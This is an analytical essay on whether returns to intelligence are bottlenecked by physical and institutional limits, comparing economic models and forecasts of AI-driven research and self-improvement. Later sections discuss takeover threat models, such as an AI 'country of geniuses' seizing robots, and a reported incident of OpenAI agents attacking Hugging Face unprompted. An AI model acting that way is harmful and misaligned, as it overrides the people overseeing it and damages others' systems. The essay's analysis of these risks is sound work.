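In a later guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. That is why they say little about self-improving AI. They compare the obstacles to AI with those in air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the enormous costs of not modernising are now obvious. A cleverer engineer would not help much there, because the hard part is getting institutions to change.

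They also say that these limits *should* lie outside the system, and they call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction. This makes it harder to use as a forecast, because some of the limits last only as long as people are willing to maintain them. A cell culture takes two weeks to grow whatever anyone decides, but a government could drop a rule that a doctor must sign every prescription. If a rival country dropped such a rule and did well, the government would face strong pressure to follow.

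Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. They make an exception for tasks where speed is decisive, such as chess, in which a human partner can hardly do better than play the machine's moves. They expect few real tasks to be like that. In forecasting and persuasion, they think people are already close to the irreducible error, which nobody could remove with the information available.

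The comparison with AI-assisted people is partly true by construction, because a person can always match an AI by copying its answers. We can't infer from it who holds the power when she can't tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice. It also assumes that the AI is trying to help her, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

The argument from slow adoption does not extend to misuse. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), another essay on the newsletter, points out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Its reassurance about misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do, and on how well society prepares. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so someone could consistently accept the economic argument and reject the safety one.

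### Power from other people

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and history, once defined intelligence in conversation as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power. If we define intelligence more narrowly, as skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are clearly not the most intelligent.

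Patel thinks power mostly comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him a great deal of authority. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy give us the wrong intuition because they are designed to isolate strategic reasoning. He doesn't deny that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives, but he argues that companies are training AI in skills like coding, which aren't strongly correlated with power.

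Patel's historical example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had many people like him, and together they helped it build a global empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. Rich countries also have better schools and healthier children, so some of the national correlation probably exists because wealth raises test scores. Patel concludes that we should expect automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than one AI to outthink the world.

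The essay is a good argument against a lone genius taking over, but a much weaker one against high returns to intelligence. Trevithick's ideas brought power to others rather than to him. The most powerful people aren't the cleverest, as we'd expect if intelligence were one strong influence among several. Similarly, the best basketball player in the world isn't the tallest person, but height still helps a great deal. One of Patel's readers asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Another observed that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share memories, and that AI systems will communicate more easily with one another than with us. If so, they could be especially good at the cooperation that Patel thinks matters most. They would still need people to accept their authority, at least while people control what the systems are trying to get.

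### A limit on intelligence itself

Chollet's claim that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound is about *I* itself. The ratio is how efficiently a mind turns experience into models that work in new situations. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* says the theoretical optimum under this definition is Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. No real computer could carry it out, but nothing could learn much faster from the same evidence. Chollet thinks humans are already fairly close to the optimum. Machines will have more speed, memory and recall, but he says people can mostly get these from tools such as notebooks and databases.

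Chollet designed ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, to test this ability. People scored about 85% and AI systems scored significantly lower, which Towell counts as real evidence for the claim. That comparison is out of date, because the ARC Prize Foundation has verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original version of the test (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). The model had learned from far more data than any person sees, so its score doesn't prove that it learns from experience as efficiently as people do. But a test on which a machine can score nearly 100% can't show that humans are near the limit of what is possible.

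Towell's better objection is about working memory. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, and writing things down stores more items without letting anyone consider them all together. His example is protein folding, in which thousands of a protein's components interact to determine its shape. Biologists worked on the problem for decades with supercomputers before AlphaFold, an AI system, learned to predict the shapes. If he is right, people with notebooks were not close to the best possible performance on that problem, however efficiently they learn from a few examples.

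AlphaFold is still consistent with the wider bottleneck view. It learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, and its cognitive advantage would have been useless without that large stock of experimental results.

### A formula for a bottleneck

Economists have a standard formula for how much one input can achieve when another is scarce. Let *I* be the amount of intelligence available, *P* the physical input, and *Y* the output. Then

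*Y* = [*a*·*I*^*r* + (1 − *a*)·*P*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

*a* is the weight on intelligence, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *σ* is very large, a restaurant could make up for missing cooks with better recipes, but if it is close to zero, the number of cooks fixes the number of dinners. When *σ* is below 1, adding more of the plentiful input always raises output, but the scarce input sets a ceiling that output can never pass.

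To see why, take *σ* = 0.5, so that *r* = −1, and give the two inputs equal weight. With *P* fixed at 1, the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*I* + 0.5).

Output is 1 when *I* is 1. If intelligence grows tenfold, the first term in the brackets falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and output rises to about 1.8. If intelligence grows a thousandfold, that term almost vanishes and output is just under 2. The other term stays at 0.5 however large *I* becomes, so output can never exceed 2.

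Other elasticities give very different results, with *a* = 0.5 and *P* = 1 throughout:

| Growth in intelligence | Output at *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.9 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 16.6 | 31.6 | 266 |
| Without limit | 2 | 512 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The top row matters most for judging today's evidence. If intelligence doubled and everything else stayed the same, output would rise by 33% in an economy that can never more than double and by 40% in one that could eventually grow five-hundredfold. With no ceiling, it would rise by 41% or 46%. Economists would struggle to tell these increases apart, because they would also have to separate the effect of AI from recessions, interest rates and everything else. The modest gains from AI so far are therefore only weak evidence about whether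 the ceiling is low, and a good year or two would be too.

Whether a ceiling exists also matters less than one might think. At an elasticity of 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the starting output, but intelligence would have to grow about seven-billion-fold for output to get even halfway there. So even if physical inputs must eventually limit AI, an enormous transformation could still happen first. For the bottleneck view to hold, the elasticity must be well below 1 or the weight on intelligence must be small.

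### An economy that saturates

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), Kording, who works on AI, and Marinescu, an economist, build a model of the whole economy around this formula. They hoped to turn a dispute about outcomes into one about numbers that could be measured.

They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers work that people could do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers the rest. Surgery, live courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching count as physical even though they take a lot of thought. By this definition the intelligence sector is large, since about 60% of workers could telework at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each sector uses its own kind of capital, and workers can move freely between the two. AI replaces people easily in intelligence tasks, but machines replace them less easily in physical work, because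 robots improve much more slowly than software.

In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, the two sectors are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so the extra output from more AI shrinks towards zero however fast AI grows. Their everyday examples make this sound plausible. Better teaching materials help a class only so much if the teacher can't deliver them well, and Kording and Marinescu know of no recipes that dramatically improve how much people enjoy food.

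The results for wages depend on two opposing effects. Automating intelligence tasks raises total output, which tends to raise pay, but it also pushes people into physical jobs, where they compete with one another. When the amount of AI capital is fixed, the first effect is larger early on and the second is larger later, so wages rise and then fall. If AI capital instead doubles every six months, wages rise throughout automation and level off some time after AI has replaced everyone in the intelligence sector. If the sectors are substitutes rather than complements, automation can lower wages more at first, but once it is complete, wages can grow without limit, even with physical production fixed.

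So in this model, a person who expects AI to make most workers' labour nearly worthless as automation nears completion can't consistently believe that physical limits are severe. People sometimes hold both beliefs without noticing the tension.

But Kording and Marinescu assume the saturation. They take their elasticity from a study of capital and labour in manufacturing, and how easily a factory replaces workers with machines may be a poor guide to how easily an economy replaces physical work with thought. They support the assumption by citing evidence that returns to intelligence diminish, including a finding that cognitive ability declines slightly with earnings among the very highest earners, but that finding covers only the narrow range of human ability. They also note that school districts that taught online during the pandemic did significantly worse, which shows that classrooms matter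 but is evidence only about the remote teaching of 2020. They can establish at most that the bottleneck view is coherent and follows from an ordinary assumption, and they are fairly open about this.

### A laboratory that automates most of its work

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones (2025) takes up Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence in scientific research, where intelligence might be expected to matter most. He treats research as a large set of tasks, and a laboratory gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever can produce the result at lower cost. For a cancer drug, the tasks might include identifying a mutation, determining a protein's shape, finding a compound that disrupts the protein, and testing the compound in cells, animals and people. For an economist using American administrative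 data, they include getting the Census Bureau's approval and completing its disclosure process.

Three quantities then determine how much AI speeds up research: the share of tasks that machines can do, how good they are at those tasks, and how badly a weakness in one task holds back the rest. Jones assumes that the laboratory has a fixed budget, that it can't affect wages or the price of machines, and that people can do every task. Let *γ* be the share of tasks that machines do, and let *C* be how many times more work a dollar buys from a machine than from a person on those tasks. For a middling strength of bottleneck (an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks), his formula implies that research goes faster by a factor of

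1 / [*γ*/√*C* + (1 − *γ*)]²,

compared with machines that are only just worth using. Some illustrative values are:

| Share of tasks that machines do | Machines 100 times better value | 10,000 times better value | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 28 | 84 | 100 |
| 99% | 84 | 2,525 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 100 | 10,000 | no ceiling |

The ceiling for a half-automated laboratory is 4 rather than the 2 in the earlier formula because the laboratory can use the money it saves on machines to hire more people for the other tasks. Making its machines another hundred times better, from 100 to 10,000, speeds it up by less than a fifth, but using the original machines for 90% of the tasks instead of half would make it more than eight times faster. For research, then, it may matter much more how many kinds of work AI can do than how well it does each one. Laboratories still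 need people, even though telescopes, microscopes and computers have long outdone them at particular research tasks.

Jones also shows that a small improvement in mach, say 1%, speeds up research in the short run by 1% times machines' share of the research budget. For a laboratory that automates half of its tasks, that share starts at 50%. Once machines are 100 times better value, it falls to about 9% because the laboratory needs to spend so little on them, so a further improvement speeds up research by less. Researchers can measure this share in each field.

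The table also shows how much the word "nearly" matters when people define AGI as AI that does nearly all intellectual work. The ceiling is 10,000 when AI does 99% of tasks, and it disappears at 100%. Software design might get very close to 100%, but drug development probably wouldn't soon, even if AI did all the thinking, because somebody or something has to handle the animals and recruit the patients.

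Jones's model overstates what AI can achieve in one respect, because it allows a laboratory to make up for a slow task by spending more on it. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how many statisticians work on it. However, the model may understate the benefit of AI's breadth, because it includes creative search across many fields only in a simple way. Jones notes that human researchers specialise more and more narrowly as knowledge accumulates, while an AI might draw on many fields at once.

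### Whether the scarce inputs stay scarce

The obvious reply to all these models is that *P* isn't fixed. When intelligence is so plentiful that output is near its ceiling, output rises in proportion to *P*, and intelligence might be used to increase this physical capacity. Suppose that a set of robots and factories could build a complete copy of itself in two years. Physical capacity would then grow by about 41% a year for as long as land, energy and materials lasted, whereas the world economy's total output has grown by roughly 3% a year since about 1870. Better designs might shorten the two years. Construction would still take time, however much intelligence was available, but the world would be changing faster than it ever has. The dispute is then about how long construction would take. The reply doesn't establish that it would be quick, and someone would have to build the first set of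 robots and factories at roughly today's speed.

The elasticity isn't necessarily fixed either. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that technology may turn physical tasks into virtual ones and so make the two sectors easier to substitute. For example, an engineer who trusts her simulation needs fewer hours in a wind tunnel. A thousandfold increase in intelligence would double output if the elasticity were 0.5, but multiply it by nearly seventeen if it were 0.9. But simulations work best where people already understand the underlying science, and people had to do experiments before they could trust the simulations.

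A further reply is that a limit on output doesn't limit one side's advantage over its rivals. Chess players each start with sixteen pieces and skill can't add another, but the better player usually wins. If two armies have the same number of missiles and only one knows where the other's are, that army is stronger. Saturation does reduce the advantage in output, however. If the elasticity is 0.5 and two countries have equal physical resources, a country with a thousand times today's intelligence produces only about 10% more than one with ten times. The more intelligent country would have to win by using its output more cleverly.

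Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*. He argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, rather than cautious ones like the hospitals and courts that Narayanan and Kapoor study. The adopters who matter most in his scenario are the AI companies, the government and the military, and at least the companies have little regulation to slow them down. This argument is strong for takeover and the race to build better AI, but weaker for growth, since most of an economy consists of places like hospitals, farms and building sites. Alexander accepts that the barriers are higher for robots and factories, but the reply says only that they won't be insurmountable and links to fuller arguments elsewhere.

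Alexander also questions whether some bottlenecks are really physical. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in hours, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because developers couldn't safely let them practise at will. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently machines learned from data, and better AI might need far less practice. That seems partly right, since a faster learner would need fewer miles on the road. But a teenager starts with years of experience seeing and moving, and society lets her drive after a short test because it already knows roughly how dangerous teenage drivers are. A company with a new kind of driver has to show that it is safe, which takes a lot of driving because serious accidents are rare.

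Alexander answers the complaint that nobody can define superintelligence by citing a partly joking 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same style of argument to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person depends on the measure, but a jumbo jet is bigger by any sensible one. This refutes the claim that we can't compare intelligence at all. It doesn't address the distinction between capability and power, since even a jumbo jet needs fuel, a runway and permission to take off.

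Alexander's main disagreement is about self-improvement. His group expects AI to start repeatedly improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and expects the resulting systems to be capable enough to make his opponents' calculations about limits irrelevant, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their guide that he was mostly talking past them, since improving a system's design doesn't remove bottlenecks outside it. Alexander treats red tape as a problem that a good enough planner could solve, while his opponents treat it as a limit on what planners can do. Which view is better depends on whether an AI could get officials and voters to change their minds, or find a way to act without them, and neither side's general picture of intelligence answers that question.

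They also disagree about what would count as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither an impressive new model nor a disappointing one such as GPT-5 should change anyone's mind about their view, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. When the *AI 2027* group asks them what the world will look like in 2027, they say it will be much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045, which they think is meaningful only for people who already hold the other view. Their prediction for 2027 could at least be proved wrong. But because they won't predict further ahead, it isn't clear whether they would have been wrong if the limits held until 2030 and then gave way. Critics find a similar problem in Yudkowsky and Soares, who won't specify how an AI would win.

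## The view that limits bind at first and are then worked around

The main statement of the view between these two is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei expects powerful AI to bring biology and medicine 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He reaches this estimate by asking of any task, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" His attention to timescale separates him from the bottleneck view, because an obstacle that limits progress this year may not limit it in ten years.

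### Five limits

Amodei lists five factors that limit intelligence or have to accompany it, and suggests how some of them might ease with time.

| Limit | Example | What might ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Animals grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones | Learning from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the accelerator data to choose among their theories | Building a bigger accelerator |
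| Intrinsic complexity | Human metabolism has so many interacting parts that biologists struggle to isolate any one of them | Tools that measure or alter one part precisely, though chaotic systems would stay unpredictable |
| Constraints from humans | Regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators | Better-run clinical trials, or science that makes trials less necessary |
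| Physical laws | A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable | Nothing |

The examples are facts about the world today, but most of the remedies are proposals, and the middle view depends on how soon those remedies would work.

### From fifty years to five

Amodei, who trained as a biologist, makes his most detailed case about biology, and he begins with what slows the field. Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and studies of people often take years. The data are also poor. When he measured large numbers of proteins at once, the results didn't show which cells, or which parts of the cells, the proteins came from. Many biologists conclude that AI can help them analyse their data but can't improve its quality.

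He thinks they have the wrong kind of AI in mind. Powerful AI would do everything a biologist does, including inventing new methods and choosing experiments. It could run laboratory robots or direct people the way the head of a laboratory directs graduate students.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Examples include genome sequencing and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining a light on it. He thinks a larger supply of talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many came years later than they could have, as gene editing did, and many came from small projects that nobody thought promising. Most don't depend on one another, so researchers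 could pursue many at once.

This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks. A scientist who has made one famous discovery gets better students and more money for the next, so repeated success isn't purely a sign of skill. Also, a discovery often looks overdue only in hindsight. For every neglected idea that turned out well, there may have been hundreds that deserved neglect, and a cleverer researcher would have had to tell them apart without knowing the outcome.

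If the tenfold estimate is right, though, ten years would bring roughly a century of progress. The time experiments take could keep the speedup well below a hundredfold. Suppose a discovery now takes ten years, with ten three-month rounds of experiments and seven and a half years of thinking, arguing and raising money. Doing everything except the experiments a hundred times faster would cut the total to about 2.6 years. A researcher who also needed only four rounds would finish in just over one year. More copies of the AI wouldn't speed up that discovery, but they could make hundreds of others in the meantime.

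Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The average speed-up is the same in both cases if the 1,000 years take ten, so he can't be objecting to speed alone. He thinks each line of research has a minimum delay, because experimenters have to try some things several times to learn what nobody could deduce. A decade leaves room for those delays that a year may not.

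New drugs must also pass clinical trials. Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the wait, but much of it exists because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and only a very large trial can distinguish that from chance. As a rule of thumb, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. The mRNA COVID vaccines won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. Trials that took about a year per drug, with many drugs tested at once, would fit his forecast.

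His predictions include the elimination of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150. He admits that nobody may be able to confirm the second within the decade. Unless researchers find a reliable early sign of how fast someone is ageing, confirming it would mean waiting to see how long people live, which is a clear example of the first limit.

### A century of technology in a decade

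In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extend the claim from biology to all technology. They estimate that the number of AI workers of a given ability that companies can run grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold and each unit of computing power does about ten times as much work as the year before. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI now contributes far less research than people do, so its faster growth adds little to the total. They think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades and would then account for most of the growth in total research effort.

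Ten times as much research would bring less than ten times the progress, because each advance tends to make the next one harder to find and researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over those ten years, which means roughly doubling every year.

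A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If technology depends only on the total research ever done, and research effort has always grown by 4% a year, all research to date adds up to about 25 years of work at today's rate. Another century of the same growth would add about 1,260 years' worth. To fit that century's research into ten years, effort would have to almost double every year.

In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human research effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. (A later passage gives ten-billion-fold, apparently by mistake.) To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the required growth to 10,000-fold, but the growth in the scenario is still about a thousand times larger.

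They give several reasons for thinking this allowance is enough. Average progress doesn't depend on the slowest field, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. If experiments were the scarce input, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of thought to designing the best ones. AI researchers could also train for the equivalent of a million years of human study, and know many fields at once.

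The first reason is a large concession, since a century of new mathematics without any new medicine isn't what most people mean by a transformed world. The tenfold allowance is an assumption rather than a result. If thought and equipment are strong complements, as in Kording and Marinescu's model of saturation, thinking beyond a certain amount doesn't help, even if there is a thousand times that amount. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a strong case that cognitive labour will be plentiful, but a much weaker one that it will be the input that matters.

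### AI that builds AI

Amodei kept to the middle view even though AI that improves AI might seem to support the strong one. In a 2024 footnote, he called the effect of self-improvement "smaller than you might imagine" because of decreasing marginal returns to intelligence. He still expected AI to keep getting smarter quickly, so the limit he described applies to AI's effects on the outside world rather than to the improvement itself.

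MacAskill and Moorhouse consider separately whether AI's improvement of itself would keep accelerating. Suppose the first AI systems to do AI research build successors that perform twice as well, but those successors manage only a 1.5-fold gain, and the next generation even less. Progress would surge and then slow. Without more chips, it can keep accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the quality of the software. They put the chance of this at roughly even.

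Amodei has since sounded much more alarmed about the pace. His *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) put AI perhaps only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the delay could grow.

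There is some outside evidence for the change. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast on certain tasks as in previous years. METR's researchers estimate that using AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That is a large effect, but the finding is limited to one company and certain tasks.

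This fits what the footnote says about the outside world. In September 2026, Amodei still thought AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He gave the same range in 2024, although he was then counting from the arrival of powerful AI. If faster self-improvement quickly removed the other limits, we would expect him to have shortened the range.

It fits AI research less well. "Smaller than you might imagine" is too vague to refute, but few readers in 2024 would have taken it to mean that its author would soon want a legal speed limit. He would have reason to want a deliberate delay only if he doubted that the natural delays were long enough. The footnote can still be right about medicine, because medical research needs cell cultures and patients, while much AI research happens in software.

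### Danger within the limits

The limits that slow work on a cure may not slow an attack. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He thinks such a "country of geniuses" would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. The best objection he finds is that the AI would have no bodies. He answers that it could take control of existing robots and design more, and that people already do plenty of work for others they have never met.

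The last point is true, but those others usually have money or authority, and Amodei says little about how an AI would get either before turning to whether it would want to. He rejects the claim that power-seeking is inevitable. He worries instead that training is unpredictable, and that some of the strange behaviour it produces may be persistent and destructive.

One of his five limits also depends on the AI's cooperation. He wrote in 2024 that an aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, and that an unaligned one brings us "back to talking about risks". People could still try to stop an AI that broke the rules, but only by force or by cutting off its access, because it wouldn't hold itself back.

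Amodei's September essay allows years for AI to cure diseases but warns that it could cause a disaster within months. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A cyberattack can move faster than medical progress because computers respond in a fraction of a second and hackers don't wait for permission.

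Even obedient AI could be dangerous if technology advanced much faster than people could make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they'd had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. AI advisers might help, but they couldn't make parliaments meet ten times as often.

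### Objections from both sides

Someone who holds the strong view can reply that Amodei has listed the limits on human researchers and assumed they apply to AI too. He says experiments need a minimum number of attempts, but his sense of that number comes from watching people. As with the chimpanzee and the helicopter, a way around a slow experiment may exist even if nobody can think of one.

This objection is right about the number of experiments, but there is still a minimum. Suppose that a million explanations fit the data equally well. To be sure of finding the right one, even the cleverest mind needs at least 20 yes-or-no experiments, because 19 can distinguish only about half a million cases. But it might design all 20 in advance and run them at once, and with an instrument that could tell a thousand outcomes apart, it might need only two. People may therefore run far more experiments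 than they need to. The time each experiment takes is harder to avoid, especially when the question is what a drug does to people after ten years.

Critics on this side also distrust the framing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei tries to look like the "sensible middle ground" when the situation is clearly lopsided, and that he caricatures people who are more worried than he is. The complaint is about risk, but it also applies to biology, because the midpoint between two extremes is wrong if one of them is much closer to the truth.

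On the bottleneck view, people can get around many limits, but doing so takes decades. Amodei's own examples support this view. Nuclear power and supersonic flight worked technically long ago, and intelligence hasn't yet overcome the opposition to them. His best example of speed, the COVID vaccines, came in an emergency, when governments and companies badly wanted the same result, which won't necessarily be true for other treatments.

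Amodei partly concedes this. He is less confident about economic growth than about inventing technology, and he guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He also observes that technologies usually spread when each person can decide alone whether to adopt them, as with mobile phones, and that those that stall tend to need a collective political decision. That seems right, and it suggests the middle view is strongest for medicines and weakest for power stations, housing and anything else that needs a permit.

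The middle view needs evidence about rates, since a "messy admixture" of two extremes would fit almost any outcome. Its defenders have to show that AI can reduce the number of experimental rounds, and the waiting between them, enough to shorten decades of work to years but not to weeks. Amodei gives figures that can be checked. Within a few years of powerful AI, major new tools in biology should be arriving at about ten a year instead of one, and effective drugs should be getting through trials in about a year. The bottleneck view would be right about medicine if the tools multiplied but patients saw few new treatments for another twenty years, and the strong view would be right if a century's worth of cures arrived in the first year.

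## How the belief moves both the date and the danger

Someone who moves from the bottleneck view towards the strong view will usually expect AI to transform the world sooner, and will also think takeover more likely. The two conclusions rest on different reasoning, so a person can accept one and reject the other.

### Lower thresholds and shorter waits

Suppose that AI capability doubles every year (all the numbers in this example are invented). One forecaster thinks AI will transform the economy once it is 8 times as capable as it is today, and another thinks it will have to be 256 times as capable. They agree about how fast AI is improving, but the first expects the transformation in 3 years and the second in 8, because 2³ = 8 and 2⁸ = 256. The wait is

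doubling time × log₂(threshold),

so a 32-fold disagreement about the threshold comes to only five years. If capability doubled every two years instead, the waits would be 6 and 16 years. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, they would be about 2.4 and 4.2 years, and the two forecasters would have much less to argue about.

Someone who believes the economy has a low ceiling, as in the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, thinks no level of capability is enough by itself to transform the world. She has to forecast how fast people and machines can build factories, and she can infer little about that from the yearly doubling.

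Yudkowsky sets the threshold low because he thinks an AI could compete with human civilization using far less computing power than all human brains combined. A simple count of neurons and synapses suggests that those brains perform about 10²⁶ operations a second, but people apply only a small part of that to important technical problems. Most people aren't scientists, and those who are spend years in school and much of the working day on other things. They also have to explain their ideas in words, whereas a computer could copy them directly. Yudkowsky therefore suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match what humanity applies to these problems.

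He gives no figures for most of these inefficiencies, so this is a hunch. One of his examples also suggests brains can be very efficient at tasks they didn't evolve for, since Kasparov could compete with Deep Blue while examining about two moves a second. The count also leaves out laboratory work, because it covers only thinking.

The returns to intelligence also affect how long AGI would take to transform the world. Suppose two people both expect AGI in 2032. One thinks it would need two years to design robots, get them built and persuade regulators to allow them, and the other thinks it would need thirty. The first expects the transformation in 2034 and the second in 2062, and new AI test scores would do little to narrow that gap. The disagreement on Cotra's panel was partly about this delay.

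### Using intelligence to build more intelligence

AI research takes intelligence, so someone who expects high returns to intelligence in general has some reason to expect high returns from reinvesting it in better AI. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* again compares this to a chain reaction, with *k* now standing for the return on thought invested in better thinking. If *k* is below 1, improvement fizzles out. For example, an AI that invests *w* units of thought might gain only log *w*. With *w* = 1,000, the gain is about 6.9, and reinvesting it adds less than 0.01. If *k* is slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the world's work. If *k* is well above 1, the first AI to reach that level improves itself very quickly by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing computing power.

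Yudkowsky expects something like the last of these. He argues that natural selection improved our ancestors' brains at a steady or rising rate, with no sign that each step took far more evolution than the one before. The economist Robin Hanson has long disputed his conclusion. Hanson doubts the scenario in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software and applies it to its system (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). He argues that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, spread over many contributors, so no single project is likely to get far ahead.

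Yudkowsky accepts that knowledge spreads between countries, which is why China could grow faster than Australia by importing ideas. But our ancestors kept pulling ahead of chimpanzees because genetic improvements couldn't cross between the species, and he thinks AI projects may be similarly unable or unwilling to share. He adds that with high enough returns, one project would win even if projects did share. If a discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, another project would be unlikely to make the same discovery in that time. That is true, but it assumes the enormous returns that Hanson doubts.

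Even if Hanson is right about how innovation spreads, progress could be very fast. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson has predicted that AI would make the world economy double in somewhere between a month and a year, whereas doubling takes about 23 years at 3% growth. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a mathematical model to show that research shared between organisations can amplify itself even when no single organisation's research can. Suppose each unit of progress at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 units of new progress there and 0.5 at the other, after allowing for the growing difficulty of further progress. Either laboratory's progress would die out alone, but together they produce 1.1 new units for every one. Hanson's reply is therefore a better argument against one AI getting far ahead of the rest than against AI transforming the world soon.

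Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether this feedback is already self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. It is if the product of three numbers is above 1: how much a given increase in research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms raise capability, and how much greater capability adds to research effort. They take the first number to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and put the second number at 6.5. The third would then have to be more than 1/6.5, so one extra point on the index, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make AI research about 15% more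 productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from the 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, in which case each point added less than 9%.

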